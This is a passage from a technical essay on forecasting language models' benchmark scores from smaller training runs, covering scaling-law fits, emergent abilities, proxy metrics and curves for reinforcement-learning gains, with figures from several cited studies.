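The direct method also needs small models that have already started to succeed. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than five points above guessing because these scores were too noisy. They found that extrapolation became reliable only above a compute threshold that varied by task. Below that threshold, the formula can't show when a model will begin to succeed, which makes emergent abilities hard to forecast.

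Companies can extend the formula to include separate terms for parameters and training tokens, like Hoffmann's law for loss but without the irreducible term. This version's average error was 1.8 points on a held-out set that included the largest runs and those with 160 tokens per parameter. Another version predicts the chance that at least one of several attempts at a programming problem succeeds.

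Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, added prompt length to their formula, since models do better when the prompt contains worked examples. They fitted the formula to twelve variants of two Llama 2 models, so the compute part rests on little more than two data points. The formula still predicted the scores of the larger Llama 2 70B to within about three points on each of three kinds of task. Its prediction for Google's Gemma 2 2B, which was built with a different recipe, was 26 points too low on common-sense questions.

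### Making a hard test easier

Some target tests are so hard that every small model scores close to zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues get a usable signal from such tests by giving the models controlled amounts of help. They show the model the beginning of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words masked. In a third method, they show the solution to a stronger "teacher" model and add its next-token scores to the small model's own.

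A number H sets the amount of help, with H = 0 for the original test. Accuracy rises smoothly with H, and extra help has much the same effect as extra compute. The team can therefore fit both together:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B)σ(β₁ log₁₀C + β₂H + β₃))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the S-shaped curve again, A is its upper limit, and B and F allow for a flat stretch at the bottom. Fitting the formula to small models' results on the easier versions gives the constants. Setting H to zero and C to the large model's compute then gives the forecast for the real test.

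The best demonstration uses Delphi, an open series of models trained with the same recipe. With the teacher method and runs of at most 10²⁰ FLOP, the formula predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute to within 3 points of its actual score of 25.9%. A standard S-shaped curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points.

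This accuracy depended on repeating the small runs. For most sizes, van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the scores of three models that differed only in their seed, which sets the random starting point and data order. Across nine forecasts from different sets of small models, the average error was 3.3 points, but it rose to 10.2 when they used only one seed per size. A company can easily afford a few extra small runs, but a researcher working from a series someone else published usually gets only one model of each size.

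The team also tried partial solutions, without a teacher, on several families of released models. Across all families and benchmarks, including Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard curve. The standard curve is a weak baseline here because the comparison focuses on tests where some models in a family score zero. For example, the two smallest Qwen2.5 models gave the curve almost no information, and it forecast a score near 100% for a larger model that actually scored 12%. Using partial solutions reduced that error to 3 points.

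The method needs a worked solution to every problem. This will be a growing obstacle for companies whose best models already solve most problems that people can write solutions for.

### Forecasts that learn from other runs

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, gave up on finding one formula for all tasks because some scores rise steadily with training, others level off, and a few get worse. Instead, they trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on the histories of 144 published training runs covering six model sizes and 24 datasets. Its inputs are a model's benchmark scores so far and the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next token at 256,000 places in a test text. These probabilities are not averaged, because two models with the same average loss can be good at different parts of the text.

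NeuNeu was given the first 20% of each new run and forecast the rest. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from loss. Hu and colleagues had even given the curve the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. However, the scores of these mostly small models don't vary much. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, always guessing the average score from the training data gave an error of 3.9 points, hardly worse than the curve's 3.6, while NeuNeu's error was 2.0.

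About 90% of the improvement over the S-shaped curve came from using a neural network on the past scores, and the other 10% came from the detailed probabilities. NeuNeu also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so a company could treat them as roughly accurate on similar runs.

But unlike the HumanEval forecast, NeuNeu extends a run that is already under way, so it can't help a company decide whether to start one, though it might help decide whether to continue. In predicting which of two runs would end with the higher score, NeuNeu was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curve. Outsiders can download NeuNeu's training data, but they can't use NeuNeu to forecast a secret run because they can't see its early checkpoints.

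Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, kept a simple curve but looked for a better input than loss. They ran a model over solutions written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model, and recorded how well it predicted each token. For example, they could count how often the expert's token was among the model's five most likely, or give more weight to places where the model was unsure. Combining ten such measures with eight ways of weighting them gave 80 proxy metrics. The model doesn't have to solve anything, so the method works long before the model could pass the test.

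Patel and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints. For ten multiple-choice benchmarks, they fitted curves to the early checkpoints and used them to predict scores at the final one, after about 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 points with proxy metrics, 5.9 with ordinary loss and 5.5 with compute. The proxies did best on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on ARC-Easy, another set of science questions, they were off by 4.9 points while loss was off by 0.1. Their main advantage was avoiding the largest errors, such as the 13-point error with loss on ARC-Challenge. Because Patel and colleagues followed a single run, they don't know whether curves fitted to small models would also predict the scores of large ones.

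The tests differ too much to support a ranking of the methods, but they show that researchers have rarely tried the kind of forecast a company needs for its next flagship model.

| Method | Extrapolation in compute | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law for HumanEval, OpenAI | 1,000 times, to a larger model | not published |
| Two steps, as tested by Krajewski and colleagues | up to 6.7 times, to larger models | 4.4 to 4.7 |
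| Direct fit, Krajewski and colleagues | up to 6.7 times, to larger models | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Hints with a teacher, van Adrichem and colleagues | 1,000 times, to a larger model | under 3 (one benchmark) |
| NeuNeu, Hu and colleagues | up to 5 times, within a run | 2.0 |
| Proxy metrics, Patel and colleagues | 18 times, within a run | 2.4 |

Only two of these tests cover a factor of 1,000, and each uses a single benchmark. Here too, a company's main advantage over outsiders is its own series of small models trained with its current recipe.

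### Same data, same loss, same ability

A company could skip much of this work if two models with the same loss always had the same abilities. This is roughly true as long as they have the same pretraining data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared more than 6,000 checkpoints and plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The points followed a shifted power law:

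L_test = K(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

The two E terms are the irreducible losses on the text and on the test, and K and κ are fitted constants. The team then changed one part of the recipe at a time to see whether the models moved to a different curve. Changing the model size, context length, learning rate or learning rate schedule made almost no difference. Even switching from Llama's architecture to Mamba's, which works quite differently, had only a slight effect. Changing the pretraining data, however, moved the curve a long way.

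Four of their models show both results. Each has about 420 million parameters and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens from either FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, or C4, a broader sample of the web.

| Model | Pretraining data | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test answers | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
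| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on general text, but the one trained on C4 does far worse on MMLU than the one trained on educational data. The C4 model does slightly better on HellaSwag, which is about everyday situations, so the educational data changed what the model was good at rather than making it better at everything.

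Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on correct answers, which a model can improve without getting more questions right, so the common summary of this finding, "equal loss means equal ability", goes a little too far. The match is also only approximate. On FineWeb-Edu, Mamba has the higher loss on general text but the lower loss on test answers. The finding concerns pretraining, before any reinforcement learning.

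*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measured ability more directly by plotting models' average accuracy on five benchmarks against their loss. The models differed in size and in the strategy used to expand the available training data, but all the runs fell on a single curve.

If the data stays the same, a company can judge a new architecture or optimiser setting by its loss alone, because models with the same loss should get similar benchmark results. Suppose a new architecture needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a loss that the old one reached with 2 × 10²⁴. The new model should then be about as capable as the old one. If the company still has the old model, it can test it before training the new one to learn roughly what the new one will be able to do.

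The next flagship, however, is meant to reach a lower loss than any model the company has, so there is no older model with the same loss to test. The company knows that the new model should be better than the last, and it may know which of two recipes would improve it more. To predict its benchmark score, the company has to extend the curve from loss to accuracy into a region where it has no data, with all the problems of the two-step method.

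When the data mix changes, loss is no longer reliable even for comparing models. Krajewski and colleagues trained a second series of models on C4 alone. Their general question-answering scores still rose predictably with compute, but their code and mathematics scores stayed at chance, which a curve fitted to the first series would not have predicted. Loss is an equally poor guide for comparing models from different companies, which differ in data and much else. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on web text and found a correlation of only 0.36 with the ranking by benchmark scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they ranked the models by a combination of their own proxy metrics instead, the correlation was 0.81.

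Companies change their training data to get more ability, in mathematics or programming for instance, at the same loss. OpenAI included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's pretraining data, and GPT-4 scored 92% on the benchmark, up from 57% for GPT-3.5. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this gain came from the added problems. The problems would be a tiny part of the pretraining text and could hardly have changed the average loss, so a forecast based on loss would have missed any gain they produced.

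The remedy is again to do new small runs, which can take very little compute if the aim is only to choose between datasets. Using models of 4 million parameters and their best proxy metric, Patel and colleagues correctly picked the better of two datasets for a billion-parameter model more than 85% of the time, with about 1/100,000 of the larger model's compute. Predicting the benchmark score itself takes larger runs on the new mix, and enough of them to refit the curve. A company that keeps adjusting its data until shortly before the big run may have little time for that.

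## Abilities that small runs fail to predict

Every method in the previous section needs small models to show some progress, whether in their scores, their rare successes or their loss on the correct answers. An ability is called emergent when small models lack it, larger ones have it, and no trend predicted the change. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how common such abilities are and whether they exist.

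### The jump and the scoring rule

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that loss fell smoothly as models grew, but some specific abilities appeared abruptly. In OpenAI's GPT-3 series, accuracy on three-digit addition was below 1% for models with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% for the model with 13 billion, and 80% for the model with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues then collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) and argued that extrapolating from smaller models could not have predicted them.

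Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if all ten tokens are right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Each token right | Whole answer right, 10 tokens | Whole answer right, 100 tokens |
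|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 70% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but its score on ten-token answers stays close to zero and then rises sharply. Short tests exaggerate this effect, because a model that solves 0.1% of problems will score exactly zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave partial credit and used larger tests, the jumps they examined in GPT-3's arithmetic became gradual curves.

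All-or-nothing scoring probably explains many of the sudden jumps, and knowing this helps forecasters, who can predict a smoother measure instead. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, which counted rare successes over many attempts, relied on much the same idea. But a program with one wrong token often doesn't run, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that in many practical and policy settings, the score people care about is all-or-nothing. Forecasters then have to convert the smooth measure back into whole answers, which magnifies errors. On 100-token answers, an improvement from 98% to 99% accuracy per token nearly triples the success rate, so a forecast that is right to within one point per token could still be of little use for long answers.

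### How multiple-choice scores drift away from loss

If the scoring rule were the whole problem, a smoother score should make multiple-choice tests predictable too. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that it doesn't. They ran five families of open models on twelve benchmarks and followed each question through the calculation that turns a model's loss into a mark:

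1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write.
2. Convert the logarithm into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. Mark the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

At each step they measured how strongly the result for each question correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at step 1. Step 2 makes no difference if one compares only the models' order. After step 3, only 40% were still above 0.75, and step 4 reduced the number further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The Brier score, a smoother alternative that adds up the squared errors in the options' shares, did not restore the correlation lost at step 3.

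Step 3 does the damage because it brings in the wrong options. Here is an invented example, in which three models of increasing size choose the capital of Australia from four cities:

| Model | Canberra (correct) | Sydney | Other two combined | Loss on Canberra | Canberra's share | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.91 | 50% | right |
| Medium | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3.22 | 40% | wrong |
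| Large | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.015 | 1.20 | 80% | right |

The loss on the correct answer falls with each increase in model size, yet the model's answer goes from right to wrong and back to right. This might happen if a model learned that the answer is an Australian city before it learned which one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But models that gave the correct option the same probability could differ by several orders of magnitude in the probability they gave to wrong ones.

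Predicting the marks would therefore require a separate forecast for each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues think this might be possible but left it to future work. They also argue that the fluctuations don't cancel out when averaged over a whole test. This is hard to reconcile with the direct fit by Krajewski and colleagues, which predicted scores on several of the same benchmarks to within about two points. Part of the explanation may be that one team measured correlations for individual questions and the other measured forecast error for the total. The total can rise steadily while single questions flip back and forth, so those correlations don't directly measure how accurately the total can be forecast. I would read the 40% figure mainly as an explanation of why benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss, not as a sign that they are unpredictable.

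### What a better score leaves in place

Some abilities still appear suddenly when performance is measured with a smoother score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compares models by pretraining loss instead of size. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained under smoother scores. Snell and colleagues found the same pattern on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, even when they measured the probability of the correct answer.

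When scores on a task stay flat across small runs, they don't show at what scale improvement will begin. A company might forecast its next model's loss to within a few hundredths and still not know which of these tasks the model will be better at. Once scores have started to rise, ordinary curve-fitting works again. On some tasks, a finer measure reveals a trend even while scores are flat, as loss on the correct answers did for ARC-Challenge. Forecasters have no general rule for telling in advance which tasks these are.

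Reversals are even harder to predict, because the trend across small models points in the wrong direction. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and judges whether taking it was the right decision. Accepting a 90% chance of losing $50 for a 10% chance of winning $5 is a bad decision, even if the bet happens to win. In the prompt's worked examples, however, the outcome always matches the quality of the decision, so a model can wrongly learn to judge by the outcome. OpenAI's earlier models did worse on this task as they grew, but GPT-4 got almost everything right. OpenAI reported this alongside its successful forecasts, as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict.

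In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed 46 tasks from the study by Gadre and colleagues and sorted them by how scores changed with loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) followed a simple smooth curve. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to interpret. These were mostly well-known benchmarks, such as HellaSwag and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), and were not chosen to be difficult.

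Lourie and colleagues got the 39% figure by checking whether one family of curves fitted the data, and they did not test forecasts for larger models. They count a task with an S-shaped curve as irregular, although a different formula might fit it well.

Whether a task's scores follow a predictable trend also depends on the experiment. A second study, by Magnusson and colleagues (2025), included ten of the same tasks and found clearly different trends on three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which used more answer options. BoolQ showed a trend in the first study but none in the second, whose models covered too narrow a range of loss. The text used to measure loss can also change which models look better. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models trained on the RedPajama dataset looked better than models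 trained on C4 when the team measured loss on C4, but worse when it measured loss on computer code.

A company can avoid some of these prediction failures by testing models across a wide range of sizes in the same format. It can't assume that a smooth trend in someone else's study will hold for its own models.

### The luck of a single run

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. To see what such studies miss, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of random seeds. In one task, models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size.

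Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run has a 10% chance of learning the skill at the smallest of four sizes, then 30%, 60% and 90%. The most likely result of training one model at each size is two failures followed by two successes. A researcher who sees this may conclude that the skill needs a model of the third size, even though the chance of learning it rises gradually across all four. About one researcher in eight would see a success at the second size and a failure at the third, which would look like a reversal.

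To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues replaced the score with the model's highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously. The groups remained. Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right, since an individual model either has the skill or lacks it, but the chance of having it can change smoothly. One change was abrupt, in that no model with fewer than three layers learned to add the longer numbers, but some with three layers did. This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

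Training large models hundreds of times would cost far too much, so the team approximated it by resetting the last attention layer and the output layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to random values. They then trained each model further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mix. With 10% MMLU questions, the models with 0.5 billion parameters again split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 25% or higher. A score near 0% on a four-option test means that a model isn't giving valid answers, so much of this split is about answer format. The split is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning, and it doesn't show how much full-size pretraining runs vary.

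*Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie and colleagues, cites Du's and Zhao's results as evidence that a careful choice of score reduces irregular scaling but doesn't eliminate it. A company can account for chance variation in small runs by training several seeds at each size and forecasting a probability of success. But it will usually train the flagship only once, so a 60% forecast would still leave it unsure whether that model will have the ability.

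### Progress that the loss does not show

Researchers may be able to find progress toward a new ability inside a model even while its loss stays flat. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), Naidu, Wang and colleagues trained small models on ten problems with known solution methods, including binary addition and finding the shortest path through a network. On six of them, the best loss barely improved over a wide range of compute and then dropped sharply. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this pattern, because loss gives credit for partial progress.

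The team then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read particular quantities from the models' internal numbers. Adding two binary numbers, for instance, requires tracking the carries, and the probes could read these from the models while the loss was still flat. Naidu and colleagues call such early-learned quantities "quiet features".

Erasing this information tested whether the models used it. In a model that had mastered 16-bit addition, erasing the carries raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while erasing something at random made almost no difference. But the results varied. Erasing the digits of the first number had no effect on 16-bit addition but raised the loss to 0.79 on 32-bit addition.

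The delay probably occurs because these problems need several parts to work together. A model that gets some carries right still gets most sums wrong, so its loss barely falls until the last part is in place.

This would be a useful early warning if it worked on large models. But the team knew what to look for because textbooks list the steps for adding binary numbers, and there is no such list for planning a cyberattack or deceiving a tester. Many quiet features also faded after the loss dropped, so a weaker signal doesn't necessarily mean less ability. Companies have the best access to their own models' internals, but for now this gives them a direction for research rather than a way to forecast abilities.

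### Bringing the jump forward

Snell and colleagues took a more practical approach by fine-tuning small models on the task itself. The jump came earlier, at a higher pretraining loss, than in models that only saw a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data made it come even earlier. Researchers can therefore record where the jump occurs with different amounts of data and extrapolate to estimate where it would occur with almost none. The hints used by van Adrichem and colleagues work on a similar principle.

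The team described the jump with a bent line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, with slope A. A second formula describes how E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E = k(log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from the fine-tuned small models. Setting D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the forecast for models without fine-tuning.

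Suppose the jump comes at a loss of 2.20 with 4,000 examples, 2.13 with 1,000 and 2.06 with 250. Each fourfold cut in data lowers E by 0.07, which corresponds to α = 1. Going from 250 examples to the five in a prompt is a fiftyfold cut and lowers E by about 0.20 more, to roughly 1.86. A company whose best model has a loss of 1.95 would expect the ability to appear after the loss falls by another 0.09.

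For the real test, Snell and colleagues used OpenLLaMA, an open series of models. They fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which were at or close to guessing, and compared the forecasts with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks the predicted jump was within 0.1 of the true one, measured in loss. They then withheld later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed:

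| Benchmark | Compute at the jump, relative to the largest compute used for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about three times as much compute as GPT-4, so a forecast that extrapolates across a factor of four in compute could cover a step of that size. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast extrapolated much further, across a factor of 1,000, but it used only problems that OpenAI's small models sometimes solved.

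The success criterion was generous. A forecast counted as a success if it missed by up to 0.1 in loss, and under Hoffmann's original formula, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes more than ten times the compute. The formula's constants don't apply exactly to OpenLLaMA, and many of the actual errors were much smaller than 0.1. But a forecast can meet this criterion and still give a poor estimate of how much compute the ability needs.

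Snell and colleagues also tried a problem closer to the frontier of the time. Meta's Llama 2 models could solve almost none of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. The method predicted that a model trained on the same data would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger Llama 2 model to check the prediction against.

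Changing the training data can also change the loss at which an ability appears. A second OpenLLaMA series, trained on a different mix, began to succeed on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. The fine-tuning method correctly predicted which series would succeed first, but it needed fine-tuning runs on both. It may also work less well for agents, which must combine many skills, because fine-tuning on a narrow task may not teach all of them.

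### One average, many abilities

An average over many tasks is usually easier to forecast than any one of them. If 40 tasks each jump from 0% to 100% at a different model size, no task's earlier scores can predict its jump, but the average rises by 2.5 points at a time and looks like a smooth curve. Gadre and colleagues found that only 18 of 46 tasks followed a simple curve, but that averages over tasks showed clearer trends. Naidu and colleagues suspect that overall loss is similarly smooth because it averages over many skills that a model learns at different times.

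A company may be able to predict roughly how much its next model will improve on a broad index, but have little idea which new abilities will account for the improvement. The rough prediction may be enough to plan a product or justify the cost of a training run. The company can also still choose between recipes by their loss, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Lourie and colleagues argue that the match between loss and ability then holds even for abilities that nobody could predict.

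Safety decisions often depend on a single ability. Snell and colleagues mention deception, writing malicious software and helping with biological weapons as abilities that policymakers would need time to prepare for. A good forecast of a model's average score is little help in predicting these, because a model could match the forecast and still be the first that can write a working exploit for a well-defended system.

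The company can fine-tune its current models on the worrying task and see whether they begin to succeed. Outsiders can do the same with open models, but they can't easily tell how close the company's next model is to the jump in ability, because they don't know the loss the company expects or the data it will use. The evidence from OpenLLaMA suggests that even the company's own result applies only to models trained on similar data with perhaps two to four times as much compute.

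## Forecasting gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Pretraining scaling laws do not cover reinforcement learning (RL) or the compute a model uses to answer a question, and reasoning models gain a great deal from both. For example, even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would have missed the whole gap between DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

RL took little compute at first. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip) to train R1-Zero with RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. OpenAI then increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. For a model with R1-Zero's split between RL and pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute adds only about a third to total compute, but a second tenfold increase makes RL compute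 nearly four times as large as pretraining compute. A trend drawn through those early years would therefore probably overstate how fast RL compute can keep growing.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, a team from Meta and several universities, forecast the pass rate and found that it rises along an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

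A hypothetical run starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 70%, a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1. At 1,000 GPU-hours the denominator is 2, so the model has gained half of the possible 40 points and scores 50%. At 10,000 the denominator is 1.1 and the score is 66.4%. At 100,000 the score is 69.6%, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds only about three points.

How soon can a team see where the ceiling is? A second curve, with a ceiling of 90%, a midpoint of 2,180 GPU-hours and a steepness of 0.89, looks the same for a long time:

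| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 70% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 34% |
| 300 | 39% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 78% |
| 100,000 | 70% | 88% |

A team that stops at 1,000 GPU-hours can't tell these curves apart. It has to train until the score visibly starts to level off.

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and held back 1,000 problems for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of these 16 times. The team then fitted a curve to the scores, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the score rises quickly and doesn't follow the curve. They tried every ceiling from 45% to 80% in steps of half a percentage point, each with 100 midpoints, found the best steepness for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest error.

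For the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 64.5%. The team continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours and refitted the curve to all of it, which gave 65.5%. Three repeats of a smaller run had ceilings within 1.5 points of their average, so the team treats two points as its margin of error. A power law like those used for pretraining, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, predicted an impossible ceiling of 100%. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total.

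This is good evidence for the shape of the curve, but the forecast was easier than it sounds. Given the fitted midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and steepness of 1.70, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain when the forecast began and 98% when the run ended. The second half could add about three points at most, so predicting almost no change would also have worked well. The team's forecasts of its 16,000-hour runs from their first 8,000 hours have the same weakness, since the standard recipe had made about 90% of its eventual gain by then.

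A stable fit can still be wrong. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted the same curve to results from a model that learns to prove theorems, and the estimated ceiling varied by only 1.1% when the researchers randomly dropped half the data points. They note that nobody can observe the true ceiling, and they don't treat the fit as a substitute for a long training run.

### Changes that move the ceiling

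The ceiling belongs to a recipe as well as a model. These are some of the fits by Khatri and colleagues:

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 61.0% |
| Same, with longer answers | 11,272 | 64.5% |
| Same, with larger batches | 10,909 | 64.5% |
| Standard recipe, Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 71.0% |

Longer answers and larger batches each raise the model's performance ceiling by 3.5 points, but the model takes over four times as long to get halfway to that ceiling, so both changes look harmful in a short comparison. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model from Meta, outperformed the smaller model with only a sixth of the RL compute.

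Some apparent ceilings are caused by numerical errors in the software. In an early version of the recipe, the software that wrote the answers and the software that trained the model calculated slightly different token probabilities. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A forecaster working from the earlier runs would have mistaken a rounding problem for a limit of the model. In the final recipe, the same fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, so the size of the effect depends on the rest of the setup.

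Runs can also fail outright. The team's first recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers were hitting the length limit. The share of cut-off answers is a useful warning sign, but the formula for the pass rate doesn't include it.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested forecasts on many existing training runs and found RL rewards hard to predict, both for curve-fitting methods and for language models that read the logs. Forecasting models trained on public runs did worse than assuming the reward would not change. None of the methods reliably identified failing runs in advance. Most of the runs came from large, well-instrumented projects, so forecasts of ordinary runs are probably worse. Khatri and colleagues' accuracy seems to depend on first having a stable recipe, which took much of their compute to find.

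### From smaller models to a larger one

Khatri and colleagues, like NeuNeu in pretraining, forecast the rest of a run that is already under way. A company planning its next flagship model wants to know the performance ceiling before the run starts, so it has to predict that ceiling from other models. Khatri and colleagues left this to future work, and studies that compare models of different sizes have reached different conclusions about what carries over from one size to another.

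The most optimistic result is from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on maths problems and fitted

log L = −k(N) log C + E(N)

L is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, N is its number of parameters, and E(N) sets the starting level. The slope k(N) measures how efficiently the model learns, and it follows a second formula:

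k(N) = K_max/(1 + N₀/N)

Larger models learn more efficiently, but their efficiency levels off towards K_max. The second formula, with constants fitted to models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, closely predicted the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model. The same equations fitted Llama 3 models well.

The first formula has no ceiling below 100%. If k were 0.1, every tenfold increase in compute would remove about a fifth of the remaining errors. The lack of a ceiling conflicts with the plateau in Khatri's longest run, though both can be right if Tan's runs ended before reaching a plateau. In that case, a company could use the formula to predict the early part of RL on a larger model, but it would overestimate the result of a very long run. It would also need E(N) for the new model, because the formula for larger models gives only k.

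Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, directly tested how well pretraining loss predicts scores after RL. They used chess so that they could repeat both stages many times. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used RL on puzzles with a single correct solution. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. The rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as the amount of RL increased, and loss predicted scores after a lot of RL better than it predicted scores before RL. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster during RL.

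They then checked the pattern on maths, using 14 checkpoints of one billion-parameter language model, and found the same relationship. This is encouraging for companies, since it suggests that a good loss forecast is still useful after RL. But Shen and colleagues could fit the ceiling only for their models with 20 million parameters, because larger models needed much longer runs to level off. Pretraining loss predicted the ceiling among those small models too, but nobody has shown that this holds for models thousands of times larger.

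A company can learn the general pattern of gains from reinforcement learning on a small model, but it may get the wrong numbers for a larger one. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three base models and found that results depend on how hard the problems are for each model. They varied how many attempts the model makes at each problem per update. With few attempts, scores rose quickly and then levelled off early. The best number of attempts increased with compute up to a limit, which varied with the model, the dataset size and the difficulty of the problems.

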